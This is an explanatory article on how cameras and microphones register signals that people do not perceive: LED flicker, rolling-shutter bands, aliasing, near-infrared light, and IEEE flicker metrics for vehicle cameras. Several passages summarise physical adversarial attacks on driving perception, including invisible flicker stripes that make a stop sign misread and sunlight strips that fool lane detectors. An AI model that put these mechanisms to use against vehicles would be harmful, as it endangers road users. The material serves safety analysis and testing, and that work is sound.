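# Hidden input channels: signals that sensors register, people do not perceive, and AI systems act on

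## What sensors register and people do not

A hidden input channel is a route by which a signal changes what an AI model receives without changing what a person perceives. Such routes exist because cameras and microphones, unlike eyes and ears, respond to wavelengths and pitches outside the human range, take readings at set moments, and send those readings through software that alters them before a model receives them. Most of the research concerns road vehicles, where driver assistance systems (software that warns, brakes or steers while a human remains responsible) depend heavily on cameras.

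In *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) lit a stop sign with an LED that flickered too fast for a person to notice. A driver or pedestrian would see a sign with a light on it, but the vehicle's camera recorded coloured stripes across it, and the recognition software classified it as a different sign. The claim that people see nothing odd is based on published limits of human vision. Guo and colleagues left testing it with observers to future work.

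Three conditions make this a hidden input channel: the signal passes the sensor and any later processing, a person does not perceive the signal or does not perceive its effect, and the model's output depends on the signal. The first condition fails if a filter in front of the sensor blocks the light. The second fails if the lamp blinks slowly enough for the driver to notice. The third fails if the stripes are so faint that the software still reads "stop".

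None of the conditions requires an attacker, so a hidden channel can arise by accident. Many LED lamps use pulse-width modulation (PWM), which dims a light by switching it on and off quickly and varying the share of time it is on. Iqbal, Massoud and Noureldin (2026), in *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving*, point out that traffic signals and brake lights that use PWM can look unlit in short camera exposures. The driver then sees a red light, but the model receives an image in which it is off.

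### From light to model input

*SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on vehicle cameras and of work on making them robust, describes a camera as a chain of optical, electronic and software steps. A signal that people do not perceive can enter at several of these steps.

In an ordinary colour camera, light passes through the lens and then reaches two filters, as *Emergent Visual Sensors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes. The first is an infrared cut filter, which blocks the near-infrared light just beyond the red end of human vision. The second is a colour filter array, which is necessary because a pixel cannot distinguish colours. The usual arrangement, the Bayer pattern, puts one red, one blue and two green filters over each block of four pixels. Car cameras often use variants in which clear filters replace some of the coloured ones.

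Each pixel then collects light for a set period, the exposure time, and produces a single number for the total. That number doesn't record when the light arrived within the period. If the exposure lasts a whole number of cycles, a steady lamp gives the same value as a lamp that is twice as bright but on half the time. If the exposure is much shorter than one cycle, the value depends on whether the lamp was on at that moment, which is how a traffic light can disappear from an image.

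Most cameras use a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of the sensor one after another, whereas a global shutter exposes them together. According to Guo and colleagues, if reading out one row takes a time t_ro and the exposure time is t_exp, row number v collects light from v × t_ro until v × t_ro + t_exp. A frame of N rows therefore takes N × t_ro + t_exp in all.

The light from an old fluorescent tube on a 50 Hz mains supply (50 cycles per second) rises and falls 100 times a second, according to Miller, Leon and colleagues (2023) in *Flicker*, a review from the US Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Suppose a sensor has 1,000 rows and takes 20 microseconds to read each one. The last row starts about 20 milliseconds after the first, enough time for the tube's light to go through two full cycles. With a short exposure, the picture shows two light and two dark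 bands on a wall that looks evenly lit to people in the room. An exposure of exactly 10 milliseconds removes the bands because every row takes in one complete cycle. A global shutter also removes them, though whole frames can still come out brighter or darker than their neighbours. Iqbal and colleagues add that global shutters lose some sensitivity in low light, which matters for a car at night.

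Vehicle cameras must capture a bright sky and a deeply shaded road in the same picture. Iqbal and colleagues put the required range at 120 decibels or more, meaning that the brightest signal an image sensor can use is at least about a million times the dimmest. One common solution is temporal high dynamic range (HDR) imaging, which merges several exposures taken one after another. Short exposures preserve detail in bright areas, and long ones in shadows. The method relies on the light staying the same between exposures. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) note in *Lights, Camera, Attack* that ordinary LED flicker already violates this condition. *A 750 K Photocharge Linear Full Well* explains that in the simplest version, a long exposure followed by a short one, the short exposure can be shorter than one cycle of a pulse-width-modulated (PWM) lamp. The lamp is then lit in one exposure and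 dark in the other, and the merging software has to reconcile the two. Some sensors avoid the problem by using several light-sensitive elements in each pixel at the same time.

An image signal processor then computes full colour for every pixel from the mosaic of filters, reduces the number of brightness levels, and usually corrects colour and removes noise. It may also crop the picture or shrink it (downscaling), so an engineer may look at the large version while the model gets the small one. Makers rarely publish what these processors do. Software also uses the picture to set the next exposure, so a signal that disturbs one frame can alter the frames after it.

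The last step is usually a neural network, which turns the pixel values into a label, a lane boundary or a steering command. Such networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, sometimes very slightly, so that a model gives a wrong output. Early researchers made them digitally, by changing the pixel values of stored images. With a hidden input channel, a change in the physical scene can alter the pixel values that the camera records. The stripes on the stop sign create an adversarial example in this way.

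### What people can see

For human vision, engineers most often quote the flicker fusion threshold, the rate at which a flickering light begins to look steady. Miller and colleagues put it between 50 and 90 Hz for someone who keeps a steady gaze on a bright source. Within that range, the threshold rises as the light gets brighter and the viewer becomes more alert. It is also higher away from the centre of view, and in one experiment in their review it reached its maximum of 90 Hz at 35 degrees to the side. A lamp that looks steady when a driver faces it may therefore flicker visibly at the edge of the windscreen.

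People can see flicker at much higher frequencies when their eyes are free to move and the light has a sharp edge. *Humans perceive flicker artifacts at 500 Hz* (Davis, Hsieh and Lee, 2015) describes an experiment in which ten people looked at a patch of projected light and adjusted the background lighting until they could only just see flicker. When the whole patch switched between bright and dark, flicker vanished near 65 Hz, consistent with textbook predictions. In another version, one half of the patch was bright while the other was dark, and the halves swapped at the same rates, which created a sharp edge in the middle. Everyone then saw artefacts above 200 Hz, the median viewer saw them up to about 500 Hz, and several people reported them above 800 Hz. Blurring the edge weakened the effect, although only two people took that test.

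The likely cause is the saccade, the quick jump of the eye from one point to another. During a jump, the image of a steady lamp smears across the retina, while a pulsing lamp leaves a row of separate dots or lines called the phantom array. Drivers can see it at night behind cars whose LED tail lamps run on PWM. In dark-room experiments compiled by Miller and colleagues, people could tell a pulsing light from a steady one up to about 2,000 Hz on average. With a narrow bright slit against a black background, the average limit was 5,800 Hz, and one observer's limit was 11,000 Hz.

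Miller and colleagues call the method of the 2015 experiment flawed because the subjects could look around, so the test picked up the phantom array instead of the fusion threshold. The criticism is fair if the aim is to revise the threshold, and 500 Hz should not replace 50 to 90 Hz in a textbook. It matters much less for hidden input channels, because drivers look around too and the question is whether they notice anything at all. The small sample is a bigger worry, particularly as two of the ten subjects co-wrote the paper.

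Newer work suggests that people can see the phantom array without darkness. Kong, Perz and Heynderickx (2025), in *An Experimental Investigation on Developing a Visibility Measure*, tested it in a lit room, with about 75 lux reaching the eye, and found people most sensitive to it at roughly 600 to 1,000 Hz. But 10 of their 41 volunteers could not reliably see it in the practice trials, even after extra explanation, and did not go on to the experiment. The thresholds therefore describe people who can see the phantom array when told how to look for it, and an unprompted driver would presumably do worse.

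The body can also react to flicker that a person does not report. Miller and colleagues cite recordings in which light-sensitive cells in the eye responded at up to 200 Hz, and a study in which people searched a display more slowly under 100 Hz fluorescent light than under steadier lighting, although they saw no difference between the two. Such flicker still meets the second condition for a hidden input channel, because that condition concerns what people perceive.

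Human vision also fades gradually at long wavelengths. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) place its limit at about 760 nanometres and report that the silicon sensors typical of vehicle cameras still respond between 780 and 1,000 nanometres. Without an infrared cut filter, near-infrared light appears in the image as red, purple or magenta. Some driver assistance systems use infrared-sensitive cameras to improve perception at night.

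Other papers put the upper limit of visible light elsewhere. *Seeing nonspectral colors with single wavelength stimulation in two-photon vision* (Emmerich, Gil and colleagues, 2025) gives the conventional limit as 780 nanometres, and *Boosting 2-photon vision with adaptive optics* gives 830. The disagreement is minor because sensitivity fades gradually. At 850 nanometres the eye's ordinary response is about a million times weaker than at the peak of its red-sensitive cells, so a modest infrared LED is invisible in practice, but a sufficiently intense source may be visible. People have also seen pulsed infrared laser light of up to 1,200 nanometres, because two photons that reach a light-sensitive molecule at the same moment can act together like one photon of half the wavelength. Emmerich and colleagues needed a darkened room, bite bars to keep heads still and a beam directed into the eye,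 conditions very different from those at a roadside.

Calling a signal "invisible" therefore requires saying who is looking, where, and whether their eyes are moving. The limit of 50 to 90 Hz cited for the stop sign applies to a steady gaze, but a driver approaching a junction moves their eyes. In daylight, the sun would dilute the flicker, and people would probably not notice it. At night, a bright sign with sharp edges against a dark background is closer to the conditions in which the phantom array is easiest to see, but only a test with people could show whether drivers would notice the flicker.

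### Unseen, not understood, or dismissed

Researchers describe many attacks as "stealthy", and the word covers three situations that call for different remedies.

In one kind of hidden channel, nobody present can perceive the signal. Near-infrared light from an ordinary LED is the clearest example. Fast flicker is another, as long as the viewing conditions keep it hidden. Paying closer attention does not help, because the eye does not supply the information.

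Sometimes people can see the signal but cannot tell what it does to the machine. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes an attack that uses strips of sunlight falling through openings in a canopy onto a shaded road. A bystander would see sun and shade, but lane detection software can mistake the bright strips for painted lines, partly because the processing that removes shadows relies so much on brightness. In simulated driving, 83.6% of participants failed to detect the pattern.

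In the remaining situation, people see a signal but dismiss it. Earlier attacks on lane keeping used patches on the road that pass for dirt or tyre marks. A driver may notice such a patch and ignore it, but someone who examined it could find that it did not belong there. Strictly speaking, this is not a hidden input channel, since the person perceives the signal. It is hard to tell from experimental results whether people missed a signal or dismissed it. A participant who fails to report strips of sunlight may have overlooked them or thought them not worth mentioning, and the 83.6% figure alone does not separate the two.

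The distinction matters for testing because an engineer who walks around the scene will miss whatever the driver cannot perceive. Recordings sometimes help. The stripes on the stop sign, for example, are plain in the right frame from the right camera. But a phone or a second camera, with its own filter and exposure time, may record a normal sign. Even footage from the vehicle can mislead, because image processors may prepare one version of a picture for human viewers and another for software.

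A missing light is even harder to catch. If a traffic signal was in its off phase during the exposure, the frame shows an unlit signal, which looks ordinary. Someone who labels the images for a test set may mark the signal as off, and the model is then scored as correct for missing a red light. Iqbal and colleagues call this a silent failure that is "invisible to nominal-condition benchmarks". With the strips of sunlight, a tester can look at the right frame at full size and still find nothing wrong, because the recording accurately shows sunlight on a road.

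## How sampling creates false patterns

A camera that takes 30 pictures a second records nothing between exposures. This does no harm when the scene changes slowly. But when something in the scene repeats quickly, such as the flicker of a lamp on mains power, the pictures can show a slow pulse that people in the room don't see because it isn't in the light itself. Engineers call this aliasing, the appearance of a false, slower or coarser pattern when a signal is sampled too sparsely.

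### The sampling theorem and the folding rule

The sampling theorem applies to band-limited signals, which contain no frequency above some limit B. Regular samples at a rate higher than 2B determine such a signal completely, including its values between the samples. The rate has to exceed 2B because samples taken exactly twice per cycle might all fall where the wave crosses zero. The whole signal must therefore lie below half the sampling rate, which is called the Nyquist frequency. For a camera at 30 frames per second, the Nyquist frequency is 15 Hz.

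Real lamps violate the assumption because a light that switches abruptly has harmonics, components at whole multiples of its basic frequency, with no upper limit. *A Linear Comb Filter for Event Flicker Removal* (2022) notes that the harmonics of fluorescent and LED lamps on mains current are generally large, so a filter that removes only the basic frequency leaves much of the flicker.

A light that varies at a frequency f above the Nyquist frequency appears in the recording at the lower frequency |f − k·fs|, where fs is the number of samples per second and k is the whole number nearest to f/fs. If the light varies as cos(2πft), sample number n is taken at time n/fs and has the value cos(2πfn/fs). For a light with the frequency f − k·fs, the same sample is cos(2πfn/fs − 2πkn). Since k and n are both whole numbers, 2πkn is a whole number of full turns, so the two lights give identical samples.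 A cosine has the same value for an angle and its negative, so the sign of f − k·fs does not matter. The samples match for any whole number k, but the one nearest to f/fs gives a frequency between zero and the Nyquist frequency, which is the range the recording can show.

*A movie camera is a sampling system in time*, a page by Tessive, a maker of filters for film cameras, describes a bulb that pulses at 14 Hz but appears to pulse at 10 Hz when filmed at 24 frames per second. The true frequency is 2 Hz above the Nyquist frequency of 12 Hz, and the false one is the same distance below it.

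With motion, the sign of the difference matters because it sets the direction of the apparent movement, as in the wagon-wheel effect. If the spokes of a filmed wheel pass the top 23 times a second and the camera takes 24 frames a second, each frame shows the next spoke slightly short of where the last one was. The difference is 23 − 24 = −1, so the wheel seems to turn backwards by one spoke spacing a second. At exactly 24 spokes a second, it seems to stand still.

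### A lamp filmed at 30 frames per second

Mains lamps on a 50 Hz supply flicker at 100 Hz. If a camera with very short exposures records such a lamp at 30 frames per second, the lamp goes through three and a third cycles between one frame and the next. Each frame therefore captures it a third of a cycle further on, and after three frames it is back at the same point in its cycle. Three frames last a tenth of a second, so the recorded lamp pulses at 10 Hz. The rule gives the same answer: |100 − 3 × 30| = 10. Harmonics change the strength of the pulse but not its rate, because a pattern that repeats every three frames can contain only 10 Hz and a constant part.

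On a 60 Hz supply the lamp flickers at 120 Hz. At 30 frames per second, it completes exactly four cycles between frames, so the alias is 0 Hz and the lamp looks steady in the video. Its recorded brightness depends on where in the cycle the exposures fall. If the light varies smoothly between zero and twice its average, a camera with 2-millisecond exposures may record anything from about 9% to 191% of that average, and it will record the same value in every frame for as long as the timing holds. In practice the timing slips. Much video runs at 29.97 frames per second, which moves the alias to 0.12 Hz. The recorded lamp then brightens and dims about once every eight seconds, while a person standing beside the camera sees steady light.

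The table applies the rule to three flicker rates. *A Cerebral Basis for Visual Discomfort and Visual Stress* (Hibbard, Allen and colleagues, 2026) reports that many car lights flicker at 200 Hz.

| True flicker | 24 frames/s | 25 frames/s | 30 frames/s | 60 frames/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Hz | 4 Hz | 0 Hz | 10 Hz | 20 Hz |
| 120 Hz | 0 Hz | 5 Hz | 0 Hz | 0 Hz |
| 200 Hz | 8 Hz | 0 Hz | 10 Hz | 20 Hz |

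When a lamp's flicker frequency is a whole multiple of a camera's frame rate, the lamp may look steady in a camera test because every frame catches it at the same point in its cycle. Sumner (2020), in *Describing and Sampling the LED Flicker Signal*, calculated how much of a lamp's cycle a test video covers. With a flickering target 20 rows tall, a camera at 30 frames per second and a lamp at 150 Hz, the longest stretch that no row sampled was 318 degrees out of 360. A longer video would not have reduced this gap, because every frame sampled the same part of the cycle. Changing the lamp to 151 Hz cut the gap to 2.2 degrees, because each frame then fell 12 degrees further along the cycle than the one before.

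So far each frame has counted as one sample, but a rolling shutter samples each row separately, at a far higher rate. The camera in *Video from Stills* (2019) took at most 27.5 microseconds per row, or more than 36,000 rows a second. Flicker at 100 Hz is well within the limit for that rate, so the light and dark bands in a single frame record the lamp's changes in brightness fairly accurately down the picture. *VDFP* (2026) and *RIFLE* (2025), which describe ways to remove such bands from pictures of screens, call them temporal aliasing. In the stricter sense used here, the term fits only the bands' movement from frame to frame. Sumner explains that they drift at the difference between the lamp's frequency and the nearest multiple of the frame rate, and stand still when the two are equal.

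The false pattern depends on how much of the picture the lit area covers. A lit wall fills the frame and shows bands. A distant traffic light may cover only 20 rows, which a sensor at 20 microseconds a row reads in 0.4 milliseconds. For 100 Hz flicker that is practically a single moment, so the frame rate determines the pattern, and the signal seems to pulse or stay dark.

### Exposure as a filter

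A pixel averages the light that arrives during its exposure time, T. Averaging cos(2πft) over a period T leaves a wave of the same frequency, but multiplies its height by a gain of

|sin(πfT) / (πfT)|

*High frequency limits in periodicity search from irregularly spaced data* (2009), a paper on finding periodic signals in astronomical measurements, describes the exposure as weakening fast variation before the signal is sampled. The folding rule gives the frequency of the false pattern, and the gain gives its strength.

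For 100 Hz flicker and an exposure of 2 milliseconds, fT is 0.2 and the gain is about 0.94, so nearly all the flicker gets through. At 5 milliseconds the gain is 0.64. At 10 milliseconds, which is one whole cycle, the gain is zero for the 100 Hz flicker and all its harmonics.

Beyond that point, a longer exposure can raise the gain again. At 15 milliseconds it is 0.21, because the pixel collects one full cycle, which averages out, and half of another, which doesn't. Astronomers have the same problem when they look for planets by measuring tiny shifts in a star's motion. The surface of a star like the Sun rises and falls, most strongly with a period of about 5.4 minutes. Chaplin, Cegla and colleagues (2019), in *Filtering solar-like oscillations for exoplanet detection in radial velocity observations*, calculated that a 5.4-minute exposure removes most of this disturbance and that a 7.9-minute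 exposure lets more of it through.

Indoor cameras can largely avoid flicker by matching their exposure time to the mains frequency. Sumner points out that cameras on cars can't do this, because the LEDs on vehicles and road signs have no common frequency. Daylight also requires short exposures, which record flicker, because a sensor in full daylight would saturate long before 10 milliseconds had passed. Sunlight hides the flicker on surfaces lit by a lamp, but not the flicker of a traffic signal or brake light itself. Long exposures also blur motion, since a car at 30 metres per second travels 30 centimetres in 10 milliseconds.

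Even without these limits, exposure would suppress aliasing poorly. With one exposure per frame, T cannot exceed the interval between frames, 1/fs. At the Nyquist frequency, fs/2, fT is therefore at most one half, and the gain is at least 2/π, or 64%. For Tessive's bulb at 14 Hz, a film camera that keeps its shutter open for half of each frame passes 87% of the variation to the false 10 Hz signal. Keeping the shutter open for the whole frame still passes 53%. Tessive's remedy is a shutter that opens and closes gradually, which suppresses more of the variation above the Nyquist frequency but also slightly weakens variation below it.

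### The same rule in space

Pixels sample a picture in space as frames sample it in time. The sampling rate is the number of pixels per millimetre, and a sensor can represent stripes correctly only if they repeat at intervals of more than two pixels. Suppose the lens projects a picket fence onto the sensor at 0.9 pickets per pixel. By the folding rule, the pickets appear at |0.9 − 1| = 0.1 stripes per pixel, so the image contains broad false stripes that repeat every ten pixels. This effect, called moiré, also appears on striped shirts on television. A person at the scene sees the fence, or a grey blur if it is far off, but no broad stripes.

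Colour filters make false patterns worse because each colour is sampled at only some of the pixels. In the Bayer pattern, rows with red filters have one on every second pixel, so red has half the sampling rate of the full grid. The full grid can correctly record stripes at 0.4 cycles per pixel, but the red pixels record them at |0.4 − 0.5| = 0.1, which produces a band of false colour on a black and white pattern. Software that computes full colour for each pixel can reduce the effect by comparing the colours, but the result is still a guess.

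Each pixel averages light over its width, as an exposure does over time, and the same formula applies with pixel width in place of T. Pixels that touch their neighbours still pass 64% of the contrast at the Nyquist frequency. Many cameras therefore have an optical low-pass filter, a thin plate in front of the sensor that slightly blurs the image. The blur also removes some real detail, so some makers leave the filter out.

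Photographs of screens often contain both moiré and flicker bands. *RIFLE* attributes moiré to the overlap of the screen's grid with the camera's, and flicker bands to timing. Moving the camera closer changes the moiré because it changes the number of screen dots per camera pixel. The bands keep the same height in rows, which depends only on the screen's flicker and the sensor's readout. A shorter exposure typically makes the bands stronger, according to *VDFP*, but does not have this effect on moiré.

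### Why filtering has to come first

An anti-aliasing filter removes frequencies above the Nyquist frequency. It has to act before sampling because different frequencies can produce identical samples. At 30 frames per second, a 100 Hz light gives the same samples as a 10 Hz light, as do lights at 20, 40, 50, 70 and 80 Hz. Software that deletes the 10 Hz pulse from a recording would therefore also delete a warning light that really flashed ten times a second.

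Extra information can sometimes distinguish a real frequency from an alias. A second camera at 25 frames per second would show the 100 Hz lamp as steady and the 10 Hz one as pulsing. Sampling at irregular intervals also helps, because two frequencies that produce the same samples at even intervals rarely do so at uneven ones. Knowing which frequency to expect is often enough. Vatansever, Dirik and Memon (2019), in *Detecting the Presence of ENF Signal in Digital Videos*, looked for traces of mains lighting in 160 two-minute clips filmed in Turkey at 29.97 frames per second. The supply there is 50 Hz, so they knew to look for an alias at 10.09 Hz. Their best measure ranked a mains-lit clip above one without mains lighting about 97% of the time.

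Without such knowledge, the result can be confidently wrong. Some forensic researchers have proposed reading the mains frequency from a single clip to tell where it was filmed or whether an AI system generated it. *Frame Rate, Not the Grid* (Wyton and Rehman, 2026) tested the idea on 1,072 clips, including the output of several video generators. No real lamp lights a generated video, yet the method found a mains frequency. It read all 100 clips from a generator running at 25 frames per second as 50 Hz, and at least 95% of those from each generator running at 24 or 30 frames per second as 60 Hz. Any brightness change that occurs once per frame, for instance from automatic exposure or video compression, adds components at every multiple of the frame rate. Four times 25 is 100, and five times 24 and four times 30 are both 120. Real lamps flicker at 100 Hz on 50 Hz mains and at 120 Hz on 60 Hz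 mains. The strength of the component at the flicker frequency separated real from generated clips no better than chance.

Wyton and Rehman then trained a detector to compare several harmonics, and it recognised all 40 artificial test cases. They conclude that telling a faint genuine line from the effect of the frame rate in a single real clip still requires an outside reference.

### The eye and the camera

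The eye's receptors respond continuously, rather than in frames, and blend light over time. According to the nineteenth-century Talbot-Plateau law, a lamp that flickers too fast to see looks as bright as a steady lamp with the same average output. In *Evaluating the Talbot-Plateau law*, Greene and Morrison (2023) tested this by showing people letters made of red LED dots and asking whether the flashing or the steady version was brighter. They found statistically significant departures from the law, but these were small compared with the huge range of flash intensities they used. A lamp that is on for a quarter of the time therefore looks about a quarter as bright as when it is fully on, but a short camera exposure records it as either fully bright or dark.

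The dots flashed only 24 times a second but still looked steady, even though the fusion threshold, the rate above which flashes look like steady light, is usually quoted as 50 to 90 Hz. This is probably because the dots were small and the room was dim. *elaTCSF* (2025) cites long-established laws under which the threshold changes with a light's brightness and area.

People do see wheels turn backwards, but usually because something other than the eye has sampled the motion. In a film, the reversed motion is already in the frames, so *Reversed Phi and the “Phenomenal Phenomena” Revisited* argues that the illusion reveals little about vision. A flickering lamp can also sample motion. A lathe in a workshop lit by old fluorescent tubes can seem to stand still while it spins, which is a known safety hazard.

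A weaker version of the illusion occurs in steady light, and researchers disagree about its cause. *The Continuous Wagon Wheel Illusion and the 'When' Pathway* describes it as intermittent and slow to appear. Some researchers take it as evidence that the brain processes motion in snapshots. Others attribute it to motion detectors that respond weakly to the wrong direction and occasionally determine what a person sees. The second explanation better fits the finding that motion can appear to reverse in one part of the visual field but not another, which snapshots of the whole scene would not produce. *No Evidence That Resting‐State Individual Alpha Frequency Represents a Mechanism* reports that the strength of a related group of illusions did not vary with the speed of a person's alpha rhythm, the brain wave most often suggested as setting the snapshot rate. This result does not rule out snapshots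 at some other rate.

The phantom array's row of separate images has more in common with a rolling shutter than with aliasing, because in both, movement across a surface turns time into position. *The Phantom Array Effect Explained Using Simple Formulas* (Martinsons, Kong and colleagues, 2025) calculates the spacing of the images as the speed of the eye divided by the frequency of the lamp. For a 200 Hz tail lamp and an eye moving at 300 degrees a second, the spacing is 1.5 degrees, about three times the width of the full moon. When the spacing is smaller than the lamp's apparent width, the images merge and the effect disappears.

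People perceive much less than reaches the retina. In *Perisaccadic perception of flashing stimulus* (Stanikunas, Bliumas and colleagues, 2026), 19 people looked from one side of a flashing red light to the other in a darkened room. At 100 Hz, 18 could count the flashes as separate dashes. Ten could at 1,600 Hz, and one could at 3,500 Hz. Averaged over all frequencies, they reported about 10 dashes, while the calculated number on the retina was 104. They could repeat each eye movement up to 15 times before answering, an opportunity a driver at a junction would not have.

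### Which hidden channels are aliasing

A hidden input channel is aliasing in the strict sense if denser sampling, or a suitable filter before sampling, would remove the false pattern. Examples include moiré and a lamp that seems to pulse or freeze from frame to frame. Some patterns that appear when software shrinks an image carelessly also qualify, because shrinking samples the image again. Bands within one frame are a borderline case because reading the rows faster would only show them in finer detail, while exposing each row for one full flicker cycle would remove them.

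Near-infrared light has nothing to do with sampling. A sensor without an infrared cut filter registers it at any frame rate.

Microphones can turn sound too high to hear into a signal at an audible frequency, an effect easily mistaken for aliasing. Besides the part proportional to sound pressure, a microphone's output contains a small part proportional to the pressure squared. Squaring a mixture of two high tones produces several new tones, including one at the difference between their frequencies. This happens before the signal reaches the digital converter, so the anti-aliasing filter in front of the converter passes the new tone as ordinary sound.

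A camera records a projected image accurately. When a picture of a pedestrian is projected onto the road, real light from it reaches the sensor in the right place and at the right time. The mistake occurs when the driving system treats the picture as a solid object. If the picture appears only briefly, a person may miss it, but a faster camera would record it more reliably.

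## Flicker and flashing lights without an attacker

LEDs have replaced older lamps in many traffic signals, road signs and vehicle lights, and many of these LEDs go dark a hundred times a second or more. Drivers see a steady light, but a camera with short exposures may record the lamp as off, too dim or crossed by dark bands, even though both the lamp and the camera are working as designed.

### Why road lights pulse

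Lowering an LED's current dims it, but its colour shifts at low currents. PWM avoids this because the current stays the same whenever the LED is on. As Wittpahl, Deegan and colleagues explain in *An analytic-numerical image flicker study to test novel flicker metrics*, PWM also gives a wider range of brightness. Vehicles need that range. Tail lamps, daytime running lights and dashboard displays often use PWM to adjust their brightness to the time of day and the state of the driver's eyes, according to *What the Flicker Is Going on Here?*, a paper on vehicle lighting.

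Lighting engineers can largely choose the flicker frequency. According to Wittpahl and colleagues, the main restriction is that it must exceed 90 Hz so that people do not see the flicker. They take this limit from a European standard for variable message signs. Engineers typically do not consider the effect on cameras. In *LED flicker*, Deegan (2018) says the problem arose because LED lighting and vehicle cameras developed separately.

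### How a lit lamp goes missing

Suppose a lamp pulses once every 10 milliseconds and is on for 1 millisecond each time. A camera exposes for 1 millisecond, starting at a random point in the lamp's cycle. The exposure catches some light if it starts within 1 millisecond of the start of a pulse, before or after. That is a window of 2 milliseconds in every 10, so about 20% of frames catch light from the lamp and 80% show it dark. For a pulse of length p, an exposure T and a period P, the share of frames that catch some light is (p + T)/P, up to a maximum of 1.

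Even the frames that capture the lamp rarely show it as bright as a driver sees it. To a driver, the lamp looks about a tenth as bright as it would if it stayed on, but the camera may record anything from a trace of light to the full brightness. In 18% of all frames, the lamp appears brighter than a steady lamp that looks the same to the driver, and in 2% it appears dimmer.

An exposure longer than the 9-millisecond dark gap always catches some light, and an exposure of exactly 10 milliseconds catches the same amount every time. In daylight, though, exposures that long can saturate the sensor.

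The random starting point is a simplification. If the camera runs at exactly 30 frames per second and the lamp at exactly 100 Hz, every frame starts at one of three points in the lamp's cycle, 3.3 milliseconds apart. At most one of these points can fall within the 2-millisecond window. The lamp therefore appears in every third frame (a 60% chance) or in none (40%), depending on how the camera and lamp line up, and this pattern lasts as long as the timing holds. On average, the lamp still appears in 20% of frames, but software that waits for several frames to agree would perform poorly in both cases.

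Small differences in frequency matter too. Wittpahl and colleagues give the example of a 180 Hz lamp, which looks steady to a camera recording at 30 frames per second. At 180.5 Hz, the lamp appears to brighten and dim once every two seconds, which they liken to a turn signal. Most turn signals flash once or twice a second, so a lamp at 181 or 182 Hz would be a closer match.

A distant traffic signal covers so few image rows that it tends to appear entirely lit, dim or dark. A large message board covers more rows, so a rolling shutter can leave parts of its letters missing. Wittpahl and colleagues warn that software may mistake a flickering headlamp for a turn signal or fail to detect traffic signals and speed signs. *Solving Automotive LED-Flicker & HDR Imaging Challenges*, by the sensor maker OMNIVISION, says flicker can make it impossible to tell turn signals from headlights or daytime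 running lights.

Cameras would miss a lamp less often if it pulsed faster. Experts cited in *Stakeholder engagement meeting to discuss the LED flicker rate safety issue*, a webinar from the US road-safety industry body ATSSA, suggest rates above 200 Hz as a starting point, and a proposed edition of the US manual for traffic signs and signals included the same recommendation. At 200 Hz, a lamp that is on for a tenth of the time stays dark for 4.5 milliseconds between pulses, instead of 9 at 100 Hz. A camera with a 1-millisecond exposure would still miss it in 70% of frames. The lamp would have to pulse at 900 Hz or more to appear in every frame.

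### Three measures of camera flicker

A working group of the IEEE, an engineering association that writes technical standards, developed three measures of how a camera handles flickering light. Wittpahl and colleagues give the draft formulas. In each formula, x is the brightness the camera records for the lamp or for a surface the lamp lights.

The flicker modulation index (FMI) compares the brightest and darkest values in a whole video:

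FMI = 100 × (x_max − x_min) / (x_max + x_min)

A score of 0 means the brightness never changed. In *A review of IEEE P2020 flicker metrics*, Deegan (2022) recommends the index particularly for the bands that a rolling shutter produces.

The flicker detection index (FDI) is the share of frames in which the lamp stands out from its background. With x_off for the level when the lamp is off and τ for the smallest contrast that counts, it is

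FDI = Prob[(x − x_off) / x_off ≥ τ]

The modulation mitigation probability (MMP) is the share of frames in which the lamp has roughly the right brightness. With x_on for the expected level and δ for the tolerance, it is

MMP = Prob[(1 − δ) × x_on ≤ x ≤ (1 + δ) × x_on]

The table applies all three to the lamp that is on for 1 millisecond in every 10. It assumes a background one tenth as bright as the lit lamp, a contrast threshold and a tolerance of 10%, and no saturation. The expected level for MMP is that of a steady lamp with the same average output.

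| Camera timing | FMI | FDI | MMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms exposure, random start | 83 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 1 ms exposure, every frame misses the pulse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 ms exposure, random start | 36 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| 10 ms exposure | 0 | 1 | 1 |

FMI gives the same perfect score to a camera that always records the lamp correctly and to one that never records it. It also does not reflect how often the extremes occur, so one dark frame in an hour counts as much as a dark frame every second. Because it depends on two extreme values, it is probably harder to measure reliably than the other two measures. The camera-testing company DXOMARK (2022) specifies a precision of 10% of the range for its modulation index and 1% or better for the other two.

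Wittpahl and colleagues simulated 24 combinations of lamp and exposure and found that FMI was highest for lamps that were on half the time. Lamps that were on a tenth of the time had lower scores, which would suggest less flicker, but the camera was more likely to miss them.

FDI detects when a lamp is missing from the image, but not when its brightness is wrong. A tail lamp that alternates between faint and full brightness on camera can have a perfect FDI and still look like a turn signal.

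MMP is stricter, and Image Engineering's *Flicker (MMP)* calls it the main measure in the standard for a camera's response to flicker. Image Engineering makes test equipment, and some of its engineers belong to the working group. The expected level is difficult to choose. In the simulations, MMP was 1 for every lamp at an exposure of 11 milliseconds, which Wittpahl and colleagues had not expected. They blamed the reference, which they had based on the lamp's peak brightness. A steady lamp at that level would have given 8.25 units in their model, but a 70 Hz lamp that was on for a tenth of the time gave at most about 3.4. With that reference, MMP for such a lamp should have been 0, not 1, so their explanation does not account for the result. They said that the working group would have to resolve the problem before publication. The choice of reference also matters in the example above, where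 MMP for the 10-millisecond exposure falls from 1 to 0 if x_on is the level of a lamp that never switches off.

None of the three measures depends on the order of the frames. A camera that misses a lamp in every fifth frame gets the same scores as one that records it for eight seconds and then misses it for two. However, only the second camera could miss a red light during a car's whole approach to a junction.

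IEEE published the standard as IEEE 2020-2024 on 21 March 2025, nearly nine years after the project's approval. IEEE (2025) lists it as active and has authorised the working group to develop another standard under the same title. The final version may use different names for two of the measures, since DXOMARK's *Flicker & Timing Box*, a tool for testing against the standard, reports a "pulse detection index" and "pulse contrast" alongside MMP. The IEEE Standards Association describes the 284-page document as a set of test methods that lets carmakers and suppliers compare cameras, and its summary mentions no minimum score for cameras.

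### Sensors that reduce flicker

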